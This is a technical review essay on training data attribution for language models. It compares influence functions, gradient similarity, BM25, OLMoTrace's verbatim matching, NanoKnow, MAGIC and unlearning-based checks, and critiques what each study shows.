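Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that fit their definition of evidence and never removed the ones with the highest influence scores, so their experiment doesn't establish that influence functions mostly fail on facts. The experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that sentences outside such a definition can matter a great deal. For models trained from scratch, we still don't know whether a page that mentions Paris but not France helps them learn that Paris is in France.

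Of the three gradient methods, K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, was the best for grammar and TrackStar was the best for facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. In the removal experiment, removing the documents picked by EK-FAC did much more damage than removing those picked by a plain comparison of gradients. Both results suggest that correcting for curvature is worth the extra computation.

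### Form and content in gradients

If gradient methods pick out texts that share the pattern of an answer, their results may depend more on a text's form than on its subject. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (September 2026) tests this by varying form and subject separately. The researchers took questions from five benchmarks, including trivia, school mathematics and code, and rewrote each set in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice from A to D, and JSON, a structured data format. They computed the gradient of the answer for 64 examples from each of the resulting 35 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they then averaged the cosines between the gradients of one dataset's examples and those of the other.

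Individual gradients are noisy, which pulls such averages towards zero. The paper corrects for this by dividing the average cosine $\hat c(A,B)$ by the coherence of the two datasets:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}.$$

Here $c_A$ is the average cosine between different examples within dataset $A$. If both datasets have a coherence of 0.1, a raw cosine of 0.04 becomes 0.4.

Datasets with the same answer format but different tasks had a corrected cosine of about 0.4. Datasets with the same task but different classes of format, such as true/false and multiple choice, had a cosine of about zero. This held for eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early in pretraining to the finished chat model.

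The result is striking, but it provides little evidence about single facts. Comparing 64 examples with 64 others gives 4,096 pairs, and at most 64 of them can contain the same question twice. Nearly all of the "same task" pairs therefore contain unrelated questions, such as two pieces of trivia, and there is no reason learning one should help with the other. A test for facts would have to compare the same question across formats. The paper also uses gradients without a curvature correction, and fine-tuning examples instead of ordinary documents.

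The paper does show a consequence for LESS, a method in use that selects fine-tuning data by gradient similarity to a target benchmark. It examined selections that the developers of LESS had released. When the target was a multiple-choice test, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common when the target called for step-by-step reasoning, and short answers were 1.9 times as common when the target had short answers.

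This is not necessarily a mistake. Practice with multiple-choice questions can improve a model's score on a multiple-choice test, so the form of an example can influence the model's behaviour. The problem arises when someone takes a high attribution score as evidence that two texts share a subject or a skill.

### How far do the methods agree?

The choice between gradient methods and text searches would hardly matter if both ranked the same documents at the top. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) compared EK-FAC, a gradient method, with BM25, a text search, on 100,000 documents. They used 100 prompts and six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and traced each model's own response to the prompt.

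For OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, the two methods shared on average only 11 of their top 100 documents. This is still far more than chance, since two unrelated rankings would share about one document in every ten prompts. With plain gradients in place of EK-FAC, the overlap was 1 in 100. The overlap also ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the prompt.

Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to pick candidates and EK-FAC to rank them, because EK-FAC takes so much longer to run. Their own figures show that this could miss many of the documents EK-FAC would rank highest. Only 28 of EK-FAC's top 100 documents were in BM25's top 1,000, and only about 65 were in its top 20,000, which is a fifth of the collection. Agreement was better in the other direction, with 34 of BM25's top 100 in EK-FAC's top 1,000, but that does not help someone who wants to run BM25 first.

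In a broader comparison, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026), Schoenegger and Roth advise against such combinations. They compared 12 methods of four kinds, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on five tasks and compared the methods' rankings of 1,000 random documents for each. Rankings from gradients were almost uncorrelated with rankings from text embeddings. They recommend that anyone who needs a substitute that takes less compute choose a method of the same kind.

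The two studies' findings conflict less than their advice. A correlation over 1,000 documents depends mostly on the many that have nothing to do with the question, while Anders and colleagues looked at the top-ranked documents in a much longer list. Two methods can agree on a few obviously relevant documents and order the rest differently. Schoenegger and Roth also used BM25 in an unusual way. They described each document by its BM25 scores against all the others and compared those scores, so two documents counted as similar if they shared words with the same other documents.

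Schoenegger and Roth also report that some methods with nearly uncorrelated rankings still agree on which of two documents is more relevant. This result probably comes from how they measured agreement. For each test example, they fitted a small model that predicts one method's choice from the difference between the other method's scores. The fitted model can give that difference a negative weight, so a method that ranks every document in reverse order would count as a perfect predictor. If two methods agree for some test examples and disagree for others, their average correlation will be close to zero while the predictions remain accurate.

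When they read the documents that each method ranked most similar, they found that the BM25 rankings often depended on repeated instructions and prompt templates. Gradients and text embeddings tended to group examples with a similar structure or type of response, even when the topics differed. For example, refusals of unsafe requests appeared next to statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date.

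Neither study retrained a model without the top-ranked documents, so a low overlap does not show which ranking is more accurate. Yu and colleagues did run this test on both approaches. Removing the documents chosen by BM25 did about a third as much damage as removing those chosen by EK-FAC with log-odds, so using BM25 to filter out most of a corpus first could discard many of the documents on which the answer depends.

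## What can tracing tell someone who is checking a model's answer?

The removal experiments started from facts that the researchers knew to be true. Someone reading a chatbot's answer doesn't know whether it is right and can't retrain the model to see where it came from. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has a free tool for these readers, OLMoTrace, that highlights the phrases in an answer that occur word for word in the model's training data. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works for OLMo 2 32B, whose training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

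### Finding word-for-word matches

OLMoTrace processes an answer in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. A stretch may not continue past the end of a sentence or line, start or stop in the middle of a word, or lie inside a longer match.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To rank them, multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and prefer the lowest products.
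3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches into one highlight, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the question and the answer together as the query. Show the most relevant documents and phrases in the strongest colours.

The ranking in step 2 places a stretch of text higher if it is longer or its words are rarer. If four tokens each make up 2% of all text, the product of their frequencies is 0.00000016. If two tokens each make up 0.001%, the product is 0.0000000001. The second product is smaller, so OLMoTrace ranks the shorter stretch higher.

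Step 1 uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the training data, sorted in dictionary order by the text that follows, because reading the whole corpus would be far too slow. Each comparison rules out half of the remaining list, so about 42 comparisons can find a place among 4.6 trillion positions. Suppose the corpus contains "the cat sat down" and "the dog ran", and the answer is "the cat slept". The answer falls between those two entries in the list. The longest match is always with one of the neighbouring entries, and here it is "the cat", from "the cat sat down". OLMoTrace runs this search from every token of the answer at once. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers of 458 tokens on average, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds.

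An expert rated the top five documents for each of these conversations from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match for what the user wanted). In an early version of the tool, the first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The developers then had GPT-4o rate the documents and tuned the tool's settings to improve those ratings. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the expert's at 0.73 but were slightly lower. In the final version, its ratings averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five. It still rated 37% of the first documents as off topic or too general.

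### What a match proves

In one of the developers' examples, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace finds the same words on several web pages, and the user can open one and judge whether to trust it. The match proves only that someone had written the phrase before, and a popular myth would also match many pages. Ai2 announced that users could "verify the sources behind key model outputs". The paper, however, warns readers not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it.

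The programmer Simon Willison tried the tool on a later model and describes the result in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025). He asked for a short biography of himself, and the model wrongly wrote that he had co-founded one AI company and worked at another. The tool matched stock phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a page about another man. None of the documents it highlighted was about Willison. A reader could take this as a mild warning about the biography, but a true statement in unusual wording would also have had no match.

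Even a highlighted phrase may not occur in full anywhere in the corpus. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that step 4 merges all overlapping stretches. If one document contains "she moved to Paris in" and another contains "Paris in 1920", OLMoTrace could highlight "she moved to Paris in 1920", which neither document states. The paper's own tool merges two stretches only if the combined text occurs in the corpus.

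Even when an answer matches a passage in the training data, that passage may not have caused the answer. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages, because the data contained near-copies and shorter fragments, or because the text followed a simple pattern such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial overlaps, the share fell to about 1%. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a smaller OLMo model also completed a significant share of 1,000 memorised passages that had been removed from its training data.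 A typical phrase in an answer is shorter than 50 tokens, so a model could often produce it without having seen that exact phrase.

Tracing can also make the opposite error and miss a real source because its wording differs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 points below that of a method that compares many small features of the code. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many other programs share.

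Matches may also miss the most important part of an answer. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), researchers applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B in several languages. The judgments shared little text with the training data, and most of the shared text was in the reasoning rather than the verdict.

### Was the answer in the training data at all?

A model can get a question wrong because its training data didn't contain the answer, or because it failed to learn an answer that was there. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, separate these cases for nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web documents. For each of about 14,000 questions with known answers, they retrieved 100 documents with BM25 and kept those that contained the answer. A language model then checked whether the text around each match answered the question.

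This last check removed about a tenth of the questions that had a match. For example, one question asked whom Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about. One document contained the answer, Rihanna, but only in a sentence about Icelandic musicians. After the check, 66% of the questions in the collection of real Google searches and 71% of those in the collection about Wikipedia passages had an answer in the corpus.

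One nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 20% and 11% of these supported questions correctly, compared with 0.8% and 1.5% of the unsupported ones. This suggests that the labels are mostly right, although the unsupported questions may also be harder. Even when the training data contained the answer, the models usually failed to give it. The best model, with 2.2 billion parameters, answered only 28% and 23% of the supported questions, even by a more lenient measure. When the researchers put a passage with the answer into the prompt, it answered 53% and 59%.

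All but the smallest models were more than twice as accurate when the answer was found in more than 50 documents as when it was found in five or fewer. Gu and colleagues also gave the models the Wikipedia passages on which the second set of questions was based. With these passages, the best model correctly answered 78% of the supported questions and 74% of the unsupported ones. They conclude that what a model learned in training helps even when it is given the answer in a passage. But the supported questions may just be easier, and testing a model trained on a different corpus would help distinguish the two explanations.

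NanoKnow helps to diagnose a wrong answer, but the right answer must already be known so that it can be searched for. Like any BM25 search, NanoKnow cannot show which document the model learned the fact from.

### An audit of Wikipedia edits

Unlike word matching, influence methods can address whether a particular group's writing affects a model. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who had made 125 edits about animal welfare to 115 Wikipedia articles on restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects.

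They first used TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients, on Llama 3.1 8B. It ranked 72 sections, 36 about animal welfare and 36 about other matters from the same articles. The animal welfare sections made up 68% of the top five results for 80 questions about animal welfare, and 52% for 90 other questions about the same companies and people. Chance would give 50%. This shows that the gradients reflect the topic, but the researchers did not try a simple text search for "animal welfare", which might have separated the sections at least as well.

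They then fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of the volunteers' texts and 118 random Wikipedia passages, and applied MAGIC, which differentiates through every training step. MAGIC's scores depend on the order in which the model sees the documents, and a pilot study suggested that a single run can contain noise that the usual check does not reveal. They therefore repeated the analysis with five random orders. In every run, all ten of the most influential documents for the animal welfare questions were volunteers' texts, compared with four to six for the other questions.

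The ranking within the top ten was less stable. A section on a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens was in the top ten in four of the five runs, and several others were in it in three. In every run, though, MAGIC's predictions of the effect of removing some documents had a perfect rank correlation with the actual results. Those predictions apply only to a single training run, and each order is a separate run, so the top ten can still change. Someone who wants to name a single influential document should repeat the analysis, even when the rank correlation is perfect.

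As a last test, the researchers trained one model on the volunteers' texts and another on the random passages. The first was 32% better at predicting the volunteers' texts, as measured by perplexity. The abstract calls the test text "held-out", but the methods section describes testing the models on the same two sets of texts used to train them, so the first model may have partly memorised the volunteers' texts.

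The experiments by Brazilek and colleagues, who disclose ties to animal welfare organisations, do not support their further conclusion that the edits have already shaped leading commercial models. The volunteers' texts made up half of the documents in the fine-tuning set but are a tiny part of a pretraining corpus. The researchers estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a leading model, but they measured the effect in fine-tuning and based this estimate on the sizes of pretraining corpora. They measured how well a model predicts text, and acknowledge that they did not test what a chatbot would tell a user.

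### Tracing an ability to kinds of text

The Capabilibara project traces a general ability instead of a single answer. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of text support social reasoning in OLMo 3 7B. They considered TrackStar's scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they sorted the documents into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They took up to 10,000 documents from each category, 5.68 million in all, and averaged the scores within each category.

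They did this for four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of the MMLU test cover knowledge of social science and of science and technology. SocialIQA's scores across the 576 categories correlated at no more than 0.22 with those of any other test, while the other three tests' scores correlated much more strongly with one another. Literature, social life and question-and-answer pages scored higher for SocialIQA than for the other tests, and technical documentation scored lower.

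The most influential category for SocialIQA was the odd combination of literature and customer support. The scores are averages per document, and the largest category in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. A small category can therefore have a high average and still contribute little in total, so a high score doesn't mean that the model learned most of its social reasoning from that category.

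To check the results, the researchers used *unlearning*, further training that makes a finished model worse at predicting chosen documents. According to the project's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), they made the model unlearn the 200 most influential documents in each topic and, separately, 1,000 random documents from the same topic. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after unlearning the influential documents than after unlearning the random ones, as the median of 72 comparisons. The figures are from Matlin and colleagues on the project's website.

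| Test | Extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only the result for SocialIQA is clear. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents did slightly more damage. Matlin and colleagues call this partial validation. They report that unlearning was also selective in two other open models, although the map of influential categories differed for each corpus.

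Unlearning documents is weaker evidence than retraining the model without them, although Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) compares the unlearning test to deleting the data. Like the tail-patch score, unlearning favours gradient methods by design. These methods pick documents whose gradients resemble those of the test questions, and pushing the model away from such documents should tend to lower its score even if it learned the skill from other documents.

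### Can a few examples explain an answer?

An attribution method may rank thousands of documents, but a person can read only a few. The usual choice is to show the top of the list. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, tested whether this gives a useful explanation. They tried to rebuild the gradient $g$ of an answer as a weighted average of the gradients $g_i$ of the chosen examples, and scored the result in decibels:

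$$10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g-\sum_i t_i g_i\rVert^2}.$$

The weights $t_i$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The overall score averages the numerator and the denominator of the fraction over all test answers. Ignoring the examples and guessing a gradient of zero would give a score of 0.

The researchers fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and chose ten examples for each of 1,000 answers. DataInf is an approximate influence function, and LESS compares gradients.

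| Examples chosen | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.9 | −22.3 | 22.2 |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

The examples that the gradient methods ranked highest scored far below random ones. Much of this gap may come from the length of their gradients. Suppose the answer's gradient is (1, 0) and the only chosen example has the gradient (10, 0). The example points in the right direction, but its weight has to be 1, so the error is 9 and the score is −19. An example with a gradient near zero scores about 0, which would explain why the lowest-ranked examples seem to do so well. A score of −22 means the error is typically about 13 times as long as the answer's gradient, which can happen only if the chosen gradients are very long.

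In a second, fairer test, the researchers took one training step on the chosen examples and compared the change in the answer's probability with the change after a step on random examples. Sets with scores above 0 usually raised the probability more than random examples did, and higher scores went with larger rises (correlation 0.58). For sets with low scores, the difference was scattered around zero. The gradient methods' top choices were therefore probably about as helpful as random examples, rather than much worse.

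The top examples often had nearly identical prompts, which is part of the problem. Choosing a more varied set from the top 100 raised the gradient methods' scores by a few decibels, but they stayed well below random. BM25's examples did much better, although Schoenegger and Roth note that similar examples did not necessarily influence the model in training. They did not test whether any of these sets helped people understand an answer.

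Tracing an answer that a model wrote itself may be especially hard. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) reworded 988 training examples and used gradients to pick out the original from five similar candidates. This worked 99.3% of the time. When they reworded only the prompt and let the model write its own answer, the method picked the original 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Some of these misses may not be errors, because the model could have based its new answer on other examples. But a user checking a chatbot's answer is in the second situation, so the 99.3% result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for them.

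### What each tool requires

| Tool | Training data | Access to the model | Computing resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoTrace | The full corpus, indexed | Only the text of the answer | 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk space |
| NanoKnow | The full corpus, indexed | Only its answers | A 326-gigabyte index and a language model to check matches |
| TrackStar | The documents to be ranked | Its parameters | About 37,000 GPU-hours for the whole Capabilibara project |
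| MAGIC | All documents in the training run | A training run that can be repeated exactly | Three to five times the computation of training, for each output |

All four need training data, which most commercial developers do not release. Many companies publish only a model's parameters, which are not enough. Brazilek and colleagues could use Llama's parameters to rank texts they supplied themselves, but nobody outside Meta can check which versions of those Wikipedia pages the company trained it on. Matlin and Chakraborty told Ai2 that they could answer their question only with a fully open model, and Olmo 3 is one of the few.

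A company could run these tools on its own data and show users the results. OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider holds the full training data, without revealing the whole corpus. But its developers acknowledge that it could expose copyrighted or personal text, which gives companies a reason to refuse. Without such a service, someone checking a commercial model's answer can look the claim up elsewhere, which may settle whether it is true but won't show where the model learned it.
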